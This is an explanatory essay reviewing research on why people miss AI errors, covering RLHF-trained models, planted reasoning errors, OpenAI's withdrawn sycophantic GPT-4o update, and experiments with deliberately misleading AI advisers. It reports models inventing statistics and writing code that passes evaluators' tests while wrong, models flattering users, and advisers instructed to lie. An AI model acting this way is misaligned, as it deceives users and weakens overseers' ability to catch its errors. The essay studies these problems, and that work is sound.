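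After training, the model's wrong answers showed fewer signs of error. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending option A and end by defending option B. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence looked more relevant. In one case, the model made up statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all of the evaluator's tests, and the code was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first.

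Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), and are old by 2026 standards. The programming reward was also only a stand-in for human approval, given when a program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this because students in a pilot study wrote only a few simple tests, and the stand-in matched people's judgments quite well. But a developer with a thorough set of tests could use those instead. The study shows that training on approval can make errors harder to catch, but it doesn't measure how much harder it has made them in the assistants people use now.

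### Errors that leave nothing to notice

If training rewards the errors people miss, it matters which errors those are. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in *reasoning chains*, the steps a model writes out to reach an answer, and asked people whether they could find any.

One study used 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short text. A model explained step by step why the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some explanations unchanged and inserted an omission (a missing premise or step), a contradiction, or a hallucination (a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text) into others. Each of 800 participants saw one explanation. They first reported whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1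 to 7.

| Reasoning chain | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% for clean chains is the false-alarm rate. If we treat all participants as one observer, their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.7 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for hallucinations. So people were about half as sensitive to a missing step as to the other errors.

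The researchers' explanation is that readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to find an omission they have to work out what should have been there. The short budget total is the same kind of error. Readers may also assume that the writer left a step out because it was obvious, and sometimes they will be right. Some of the planted omissions may not have struck people as errors.

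Participants who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, almost the same as for clean chains, while those who caught one rated it at 1.99. Trust was not high even for clean chains, which scored below the middle of the scale. In 27.5% of omission trials, the participant missed the error and also rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, about twice the share for the other two error types.

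That doesn't prove that noticing an error lowers trust. The researchers couldn't choose who noticed, and people who already disagreed with a verdict may have searched harder for faults. Everyone also answered the error question before the trust question, and reporting an error may have lowered some people's trust ratings. The detection rates are probably also higher than they would be in everyday use. Park and colleagues compare the task to ordinary skimming, but few people who skim a chatbot's answer have just read a question about whether it contains an error.

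The team also examined reasoning chains that six models wrote without planted errors. Omissions were the most common fault. The paper puts them at roughly 56% to 68% of chains, but it also gives an overall error rate of 23% for one of the models, so the larger figures are probably shares of the errors. Words that expressed certainty, such as "definitely", appeared in about 35% to 50% of the models' outputs, and words that expressed doubt in about 24% to 48%. (In the main experiment, people reported fewer errors when the wording was confident.)

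We would expect this from training on approval. If raters catch most contradictions but miss most omissions, training will remove contradictions faster than omissions. Wen and colleagues saw part of this pattern when their model's arguments became more consistent without becoming more accurate. But any short explanation leaves steps out, so omissions could be common for reasons unrelated to RLHF.

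### Errors that bring no complaint

After a model's release, its users become another source of ratings. They can press a thumbs-down button or tell the assistant that it is wrong, but only about errors they notice:

complaints per answer = P(wrong) × P(noticed | wrong) × P(reported | noticed)

A developer who counts complaints can't tell whether an assistant is making fewer errors or users are noticing fewer of them. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and users report every error they notice but never complain about right answers. If they accept 41% of the wrong answers, as people did before RLHF in the first reading experiment, the developer receives 59 complaints. If they accept 65.1%, as people did after RLHF, the developer receives 35. Complaints fall by about 40%, although the assistant is no more accurate.

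In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and had to withdraw it within days. The update had made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

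OpenAI's usual checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable numbers, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

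This is OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, and the company made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It also concerns flattery and bad encouragement rather than wrong facts. But it shows that users' approval can make a model seem successful while it is getting worse. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company can learn much less from the absence of one. Flattery is visible in the response itself, and OpenAI recognised the problem within a weekend, whereas a plausible wrong date could go unreported for years.

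Missing complaints matter because complaints can help models fix their answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had criticised or corrected an answer, and tested whether models could improve the answer with and without the user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed it in 26% without the comment and 53% with it. Another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations, so the exact rates are rough.

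In a cleaner test, the researchers planted errors in good answers, and the AI model's decisions agreed well with the human checkers'. Even just saying that the answer was wrong raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 59.5%. In one example of a planted error, a database command for deleting inactive accounts is missing its last few words, so it deletes every account. A user who notices the missing words can say so and will probably get a correct command, but otherwise will run the faulty one.

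These experiments tested whether models could revise an answer, not whether they learned anything lasting from the comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they haven't shown it.

Developers could fill the gap by having another AI model judge the answers. The researchers tested this on the real conversations where only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, chose the fixed answer in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. In the rest, it chose the unfixed answer or rated the two equal. The researchers found signs that it favoured changes in style over changes in substance.

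Gemini 3 Flash had a related weakness when it judged the smaller model's attempts to repair planted errors. It picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed unaided, but 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with the comment. An AI judge is therefore a weaker substitute for a user's complaint on errors that a model can't find without one.

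## Can people learn that an assistant is unreliable without being told when it was wrong?

Someone who misses every individual error might still learn, over many answers, that an assistant is unreliable. People judge the reliability of colleagues and newspapers without checking every claim. A user who could do the same with an assistant would know to check its work even when no single answer looked wrong. But the user would need some evidence of how often the assistant has been right, and the clearest evidence is ground-truth feedback, which tells them whether an answer was correct.

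*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people can learn that an assistant is unreliable without being told when it was wrong.

### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students at an American university answered 30 two-option questions. One asked what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the water. The level falls, because the rock pushes aside its own weight of water while in the canoe but only its own volume, which is less, once it sinks. In a pilot study, only 19% of students got this question right, and the average over all 30 questions was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

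The students then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

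The fifth conversation, which was the test, concerned a question the student had felt very unsure about. The adviser always argued against the student's first answer, which was right in half of the cases. Jones and colleagues counted how many students switched to the adviser's answer. They then repeated the experiment with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched in the fifth, with feedback | Switched in the fifth, without feedback |
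|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The adviser's record affected how often students switched to its answer only when they received feedback, and even then less than it should have. Students who had just seen the adviser get all four questions wrong still switched to its answer 61% of the time. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The instructions had warned all students that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically.

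The conversations did not help students overall. In the first experiment, their average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### Giving up answers they were sure of

These two experiments ran at different times, and students are easy to sway on questions they feel unsure about. The third experiment dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and dropped the adviser that was right half the time. For the last conversation, they chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser argued for the wrong answer every time, so anyone who switched gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of.

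About half of the students saw a one-line hint from an "experimental AI assistant" instead of having a conversation. The hint named an answer but gave no reason for it.

| | Switched, after a record that was always right | Switched, after a record that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
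| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students who talked to the adviser were much more likely to follow it if it had been right before. Without feedback, slightly more students followed the adviser that had always been wrong than the one that had been right, but the difference could easily be chance. Only 97 students talked to the adviser without getting feedback, so the study could have missed a small benefit from a good record. Based on the paper's statistics, a good record might have raised the odds of switching by a factor of up to about 1.6 without feedback, compared with an estimated factor of 12 with it.

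Students followed hints much less often than arguments, but feedback helped them tell good hints from bad ones about as well as it helped them tell good advisers from bad ones. So students may have treated the adviser like a fuel gauge, relying on it if it had been accurate before, without needing to build a relationship with it over several conversations.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advice and lose it rather than gain it. That fits the first two experiments, where even students with no feedback followed the adviser about 90% of the time. It fits the third less well, because feedback raised the always-right adviser's success from 38% to 67%. Students may have gained trust in the adviser, but they may also have lost trust in themselves, since the feedback showed that they had been wrong about two answers they felt sure of.

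### What students noticed without feedback

Students without feedback could still partly tell the adviser's true claims from its false ones. In the first conversation of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 88% of its true claims but only 54% of its false ones. The adviser had no track record yet, so the students must have been responding to something in the claims or the arguments.

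This result is less certain than it looks. In the first conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 65% of true claims and 59% of false ones, a gap that could be due to chance. A clear gap (81% and 48%) appeared only when the researchers combined data from the first four conversations.

Across suitable conversations pooled from all four experiments, the advantage of true claims depended on people's initial confidence. It was about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 at 90%. People who were sure and correct were hard to talk out of their answer, presumably because they knew enough to resist. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

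The advantage also appeared only in conversation. Students without feedback who saw bare hints accepted false ones about as often as true ones. Examining an argument for a false claim can expose its flaws. One question asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 admitted the mistake in 54% of conversations. Such admissions were rare on most other questions. Without them, the pooled advantage for true claims shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8 and is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

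Students' ratings of the adviser partly reflected its errors too. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it had said things that were wrong. Students without feedback gave the always-right adviser 3.0 on average. They gave 4.0 to both the adviser that was wrong half the time and the one that was wrong every time, so they couldn't tell those two apart. With feedback, the averages were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, respectively.

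Students who noticed and resisted several false claims were still just as easy to persuade in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. This is plausible, because concluding that an adviser is usually wrong takes confidence about several answers, none of which anyone had confirmed, whereas rejecting a claim about sourdough takes knowledge of only one question.

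Even with feedback, students didn't learn why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser had been instructed to mislead students, but the students it advised rated that explanation (5.9 out of 7) about as likely as honest errors (5.7).

These experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways. The model was trying to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant usually gives its own answer and may back down if the user objects. Students earned nothing for being right, had to choose between two options, and couldn't look anything up, as a suspicious user normally would. Everything took place in a single session. On the other hand, the difference between a model that is always right and one that is always wrong is the largest possible difference in reliability. If students couldn't detect it in four conversations, users are unlikely to detect the difference between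 an assistant that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 98% of the time.

### Would people do better with a human adviser?

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers recruited American adults online and gave everyone feedback. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI.

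The AI persuaded people in 90% of final conversations after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was also more persuasive than human advisers from the start. When it disagreed with someone in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers.

The human advisers often argued badly, so these results don't show that people ignore human advisers' records. The advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A listener who learns that the adviser was right but remembers a silly argument has little reason to trust the next one.

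The AI's messages were also about four times as long. So the experiment shows that a current AI is more persuasive than an untrained stranger on these questions, but not whether people would react differently to the same words from a person. Because everyone received feedback, the experiment also can't show whether people learn more about a human adviser than about an AI without feedback.

### How people have judged advisers without feedback

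Older experiments found that people can sometimes learn how good a human adviser is without seeing the right answers. In a 2000 experiment that Jones and colleagues describe, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events and gave them an adviser's estimates. People can tell a lot about an adviser from such estimates. An adviser who says the US constitution was signed between 1100 and 2020 evidently doesn't know, one who says 1450 is obviously wrong, and one who says 1778 may jog the listener's memory of the true date.

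A choice between two options gives users much less evidence of unreliability, because an answer like "the water level goes up" can't be wildly wrong in the way that 1450 is. The AI adviser could also explain away an answer that seemed odd. Users who ask for dates, prices or totals may therefore be more likely to notice an unreliable assistant than these students were, if they roughly know the right figure.

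Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people can use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. Under this "agreement-in-confidence" hypothesis, people come to trust an adviser who agrees with them when they feel sure, and agreement counts for less when they are only guessing. This is sensible if people are usually right when they feel sure.

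A little algebra shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that a user is right on a share q of the two-option questions they feel sure about, that an assistant is right on a share a of them, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If the user is right 90% of the time, an assistant that is always right will agree with them on 90% of these questions, and one that is always wrong will agree on 10%. The user could hardly miss the difference. If the user is right only 50% of the time, both assistants will agree with them on exactly half of the questions, and agreement carries no information at all. In general, the difference in agreement between two assistants is

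(2q − 1) × (difference in accuracy)

When people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were at least 90% confident, they were right 55% of the time. At that rate, an assistant that is always right would agree with them only 10 percentage points more often than one that is always wrong.

The researchers removed this cue altogether. In the first two experiments, the first four conversations covered two questions the student had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently answered incorrectly. The always-right adviser agreed with the student's correct answers and disagreed with the incorrect ones, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. With either adviser, the student therefore saw two agreements and two disagreements.

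This probably explains much of the contrast with the older work. It also means the experiments show only that people fail to judge an assistant without feedback when their own confident beliefs don't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An experienced accountant who asks about bookkeeping has more accurate beliefs to compare with the answers, and might do better. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject is closer to the students' position.

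### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that only a few studies have examined how people rely on AI when feedback is scarce, and singles out Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021). In its three randomised experiments, people who had no information about a model's performance based their reliance on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. So without feedback, people seem to judge a machine by its agreement with them, much as they judge a human adviser. The effect also depended on how sure people were about the cases where they and the model disagreed, and it changed once they received information about the model's overall performance.

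A user's mistakes are often related to the assistant's, but the formula assumes they aren't. If the assistant confidently repeats a popular misconception that the user is also sure of, the user will trust it more because of the error. Users with mistaken beliefs will also tend to trust the assistant less when it corrects them.

An assistant that agrees with whatever the user already thinks can also score well on this test without being any more accurate. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 would presumably have done well.

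### Following an assistant that is often wrong

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people had to talk to an adviser that was trying to persuade them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to ask for help. Participants solved seven puzzles like the one about the bat and ball, each with a chat window beside it that gave access to GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the tempting wrong answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the correct answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way.

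The three main studies had 1,294 participants, and a small additional online sample brought the total to 1,372. A separate group worked without AI in Study 1, while everyone in Studies 2 and 3 solved one puzzle without it. The follow rates in this table cover only the puzzles for which people consulted the model, which were a little over half of the puzzles in the first two studies.

| Study | Condition | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
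|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (359 people) | – | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2 (485 people) | No time limit | 46.9% | – | – | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| | 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | – | – | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3 (450 people) | No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| | Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

People followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice unless they received pay and feedback. Time pressure made them less accurate, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. In Study 2, participants with no time limit who used the chat at least twice solved 80.0% of the puzzles when the model was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

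Shaw and Nave define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across the three studies, when people consulted the model and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count these cases as surrender.

That figure probably overstates the AI's influence. The model's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and people without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. Many of those who "followed" the model would have given the same answer without it. Following an answer also doesn't show how much thought went into it, since someone can consider "10 cents" for a minute and still find it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% in Study 1 is a better measure of the harm because it compares people with and without the assistant and includes those who never opened the chat.

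The wrong answers also matched users' intuitions. A user who already thinks the answer is "10 cents" and then reads it in the chat window may see this as confirmation. If Lu and Yin are right about how people judge a model, this kind of error could even make the assistant seem more trustworthy.

Users' confidence did not reliably reflect the AI's errors. In Study 1, people with access to the AI rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, versus 65.3% for people without it. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher, assuming the model's right and wrong answers were evenly split. People who happened to receive more wrong answers weren't reliably less confident than those who received fewer. In Study 3, where confidence was measured after every puzzle, it did not detectably differ between puzzles the model got right and those it got wrong.

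### Who was more likely to follow wrong answers?

People's accuracy depended more on the model's answers if they said they trusted AI. It depended less on those answers if they did well on a short reasoning test, and slightly less if they were high in *need for cognition*, the psychological term for enjoying effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition were somewhat harder to persuade.

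The link with trust is the strongest of the three but the hardest to interpret, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles. They may have followed the model because they trusted it, or reported more trust because they had just followed it.

### Pay and feedback together

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. That group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice it received, compared with 20.0% in the group with neither pay nor feedback.

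They also followed correct advice slightly more often, which suggests they had become better at telling which answers were wrong, not just more suspicious of the model. In a signal detection analysis that treats each group as one observer, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2, while the criterion changed little (from 1.0 to 0.8).

Because participants received pay and feedback together, the study can't show which of them helped, or how. The money may have made people work harder. The feedback may have taught them that the assistant was unreliable. It may also have taught them that obvious answers to the puzzles could be wrong, which would lead them to check the next one more carefully, whoever suggested it.

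Some evidence suggests that the improvement didn't come mainly from learning about the assistant. Accuracy in the group with pay and feedback was 22 percentage points higher on the puzzle without AI and 15 points higher on puzzles where the AI was wrong. Learning only that the assistant was unreliable would not have helped anyone on the puzzle without AI.

Two more groups, one with only pay and one with only feedback, would separate the effects. Comparing earlier and later puzzles could also help. If money made people work harder, they should have rejected more wrong answers from the first puzzle on, whereas if feedback taught them something, they should have improved as they went along.

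Other experiments have tested feedback and payment for accuracy separately. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for accuracy but gave them no feedback, and most still adopted the AI's wrong answers. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without paying for accuracy, and participants changed how much they relied on the adviser. Feedback therefore seems more promising, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

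### Why everyday feedback teaches so little

Experiments often provide feedback that ordinary users don't have. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports a study in which participants saw after each question whether the model had been right. The paper warns that people who get this feedback can quickly work out how reliable a model is, while people in practical settings may never find out.

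The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if feedback is prompt, accurate and plentiful, so that people learn the right lessons from experience. Tennis is an example, because players see where every ball lands. He called an environment *wicked* if feedback is missing, late or misleading. People in such an environment can gain years of experience and grow more confident without getting any better.

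The students who saw the correct answer after every conversation were in a kind learning environment, meaning one with reliable feedback. Much everyday use of AI happens in something closer to a wicked environment, where feedback is missing or misleading, partly because people mostly ask an assistant about things they can't judge for themselves.

Feedback from the world can be delayed and ambiguous, as when a budget runs over at the end of the year. Jones and colleagues point out that it can also be absent, because much advice about relationships or politics is never shown to be right or wrong.

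Feedback can also be *selective*, which is harder to notice because the user does see results. *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) analyses this problem using decisions such as hiring. An employer sees how the people they hired turn out but rarely learns how the rejected candidates would have done. If most applicants would have done the job well, most of those hired will too, so even a worthless selection method will seem to work.

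The same reasoning applies to a user who decides by feel which of an assistant's answers to use. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time and the user's feelings are unrelated to whether an answer is right. Then 95% of the answers the user accepts will still be right, and the user may conclude that they have a good eye for errors. They seldom find out whether the answers they rejected were right, so those answers can't correct this impression.

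Selective feedback also makes an assistant look more reliable than it is. If only one in five of its errors comes to light, an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time will appear to be wrong 1% of the time. The user's own work can make it look better still. Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out that employers train the people they hire, so some of the later success comes from the training and not from a good choice. Similarly, a user who tidies up an assistant's draft before sending it, and then gets a friendly reply, may credit the assistant with both the improved draft and the reply.

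Some tasks are kind in one respect and wicked in another. After a hundred coding tasks, a programmer may know very well how often the assistant's code crashes and have little idea how often it contains a silent error. (Whether seeing a crash makes people look for silent errors is a separate question.)

Most users get some feedback, but it is incomplete. Jones and colleagues gave either an authoritative answer every time or no answer, so their results don't show how much feedback is enough. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment but giving students the right answer after only one conversation in four, or only at a second session a month later.

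## Why does checking decline as an assistant seems to do well?

In those experiments, the researchers gave some of the students feedback. Most users have to get their own, and the surest way is to check an answer against other evidence. A user who checks less finds fewer errors, so the assistant looks more reliable and seems to need even less checking, although it may not have changed.

### How fewer checks improve an assistant's record

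Suppose an assistant produces 200 outputs and 5% of them, or 10, are wrong. The user checks a random share of the outputs, and a check of a wrong output has a 60% chance of finding the error. Of the errors that checking doesn't find, 10% surface by themselves, perhaps because a total looks absurd or a customer complains. If the user checks a share c of the outputs, the number of errors they learn about is, on average,

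10 × [0.6c + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6c)]

| Outputs checked | Errors found by checking | Errors that surface by themselves | Errors the user knows about | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 3.2% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.6% |
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5% |

A user who goes from checking 20% of outputs to 5% learns about roughly 40% fewer errors. The assistant seems to have improved, but it still gets 10 outputs wrong, and more of those errors now stay in the work.

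How far checking declines depends on how many errors surface by themselves. Suppose a user checks a share of each batch equal to ten times the apparent error rate in the previous one. If they start at 20%, they will on average check about 10% of the next batch, then 8%, and settle just below 7%. If no errors surfaced by themselves, the same user would go from 20% to 6% to 2% and soon stop checking.

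The user mistakenly divides the errors they know about by all 200 outputs. If they divided by only the outputs they had checked, they would get an error rate of 3% whether they checked 40 outputs and found 1.2 errors on average, or checked 10 and found 0.3. Correcting for the 40% of errors that a check misses would then give the true rate of 5%. But few people know what share of errors their own checks miss, and a handful of checks is weak evidence anyway. Someone who checks 10 of the 200 outputs will find no errors nearly three times in four, so even the correct division will usually give an error rate of zero.

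Checks may also become less effective over time. In the opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein imagines a hiring manager who uses an AI system to summarise and rank job applications. The manager reads fewer applications and gradually becomes less sure what a strong candidate looks like. If that happens, the 60% in the example would fall too, and the assistant's record would look even better.

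### Watching a machine that usually works

Research on automation complacency began with aircraft. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. The researchers told participants that the system wasn't completely reliable and they had to catch whatever it missed.

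Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, and it corrected either 14 faults (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) in every block. For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels. Everyone worked for two hours over four sessions, and in the last 20 minutes the automation corrected nothing.

People whose automation varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose automation was constantly reliable caught far fewer, and the difference was statistically significant from the second block onwards. This second group improved when the automation failed completely, but still caught fewer faults than the first.

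Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no detectable difference among people with constant automation. Those who had seven faults to catch in each block did about as badly as those who had two. Each of these subgroups probably had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers had predicted that constancy would matter because they thought people who see a device behave the same way each time form an opinion of it early and stop revising it.

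The checking loop could also have contributed. When neither the automation nor the participant responded to a fault, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. A participant busy with the joystick might never have known about the fault, so automation that missed seven faults could have left almost as good an impression as automation that missed two.

A year later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people on this kind of simulation. Again, people did much worse when the automation's reliability was constant, after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So the complacency came at least partly from having other things to do. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research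 in 2010 and drew the same conclusion about competing tasks. They also found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

AI users almost always have something else to do, which is often why they asked the assistant. Constant reliability is harder to carry over, because an assistant's accuracy can differ greatly from one kind of question to another. That variation might make users behave like the more alert group, but only if they notice the errors. An assistant that is right 98% of the time about cooking and 70% of the time about tax law will seem equally reliable on both to someone who can't spot a mistake in either.

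### Do people check language models less over time?

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports that participants checked less over the course of a short experiment, in which they answered questions about videos in three rounds. Between the first round and the third, 10% fewer participants watched the relevant part of a short video without asking the AI assistant, and 15% more asked the assistant without watching. For long videos, the decrease was 6% and the increase was 17%.

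These figures combine people who had a helpful assistant with people who had a deceptive one. The deceptive assistant made some people more careful. For short videos, the share who asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video was 7.9% with the helpful version and 15.7% with the deceptive one. For long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. Most people still didn't check in this way. Participants may also have drifted towards the assistant because they became bored with the videos or quicker at using the chat.

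*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared tools for checking AI answers, describes another way the loop might start. Participants who saw explanations written by a language model may have accepted more of its answers, taken their own acceptance as evidence that the system was accurate, and trusted it more. The paper offers this as one interpretation and suggests that the higher trust could then lead to less critical checking.

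Some people are willing to skip checks before an assistant has a track record. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 63 people who had briefly used an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. Twenty-two (34.9%) said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. People who expected the system to save them more time were somewhat more willing to do so (a correlation of 0.30), although none of them had completed a full review with it.

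Surveys of ordinary use also find little checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI-generated content. In another survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they trusted AI output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. Both surveys rely on self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the same people used to check more.

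The evidence therefore supports only parts of the loop. To test all of it, researchers would have to hold an assistant's error rate at a known level, follow its users for months, and record how much they checked, what they found and how reliable they thought the assistant was. A control group could receive a monthly report of the true error rate. If the loop is real, checking should fall further in the group without the report.

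### Are rare errors harder to see?

Even when people check, they may miss rare errors for the same reason they miss rare targets in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked participants to look for a target among overlapping images of objects. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. When targets were rare, they also gave up sooner on displays without one.

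Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of these misses were slips of the finger. They thought people who press "no target" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it again just before they see the target. They asked 20 people to find tools among other objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer by pressing another key.

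| Displays with a target | Targets missed, no corrections | Targets missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct themselves, the remaining increase in misses was no longer statistically reliable. But the group had only ten people, so this is weak evidence that rarity had no effect.

Haste does not seem to be the whole explanation, because making people slow down did not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security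 officers, and in drivers looking for road hazards. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect.

People seldom read an assistant's answers as fast as one every three seconds, so a recent result about feedback matters more for AI users than the dispute about slips. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. When targets were rarer, the 106 people who received feedback after each display missed more targets. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms.

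At first sight this is good news for people who use AI without feedback, since rarity alone might not make them miss more. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, and the people who couldn't correct their answers missed three times as many targets when targets were rare. The difference may be that Fleck and Mitroff told people how common targets would be before each set of displays. Cox suggests that feedback makes people confident that targets are rare, so they demand more evidence before they report one. Being told could have the same effect. (Cox's rarer targets were also ten times as common as Fleck and Mitroff's, which might explain the difference instead.)

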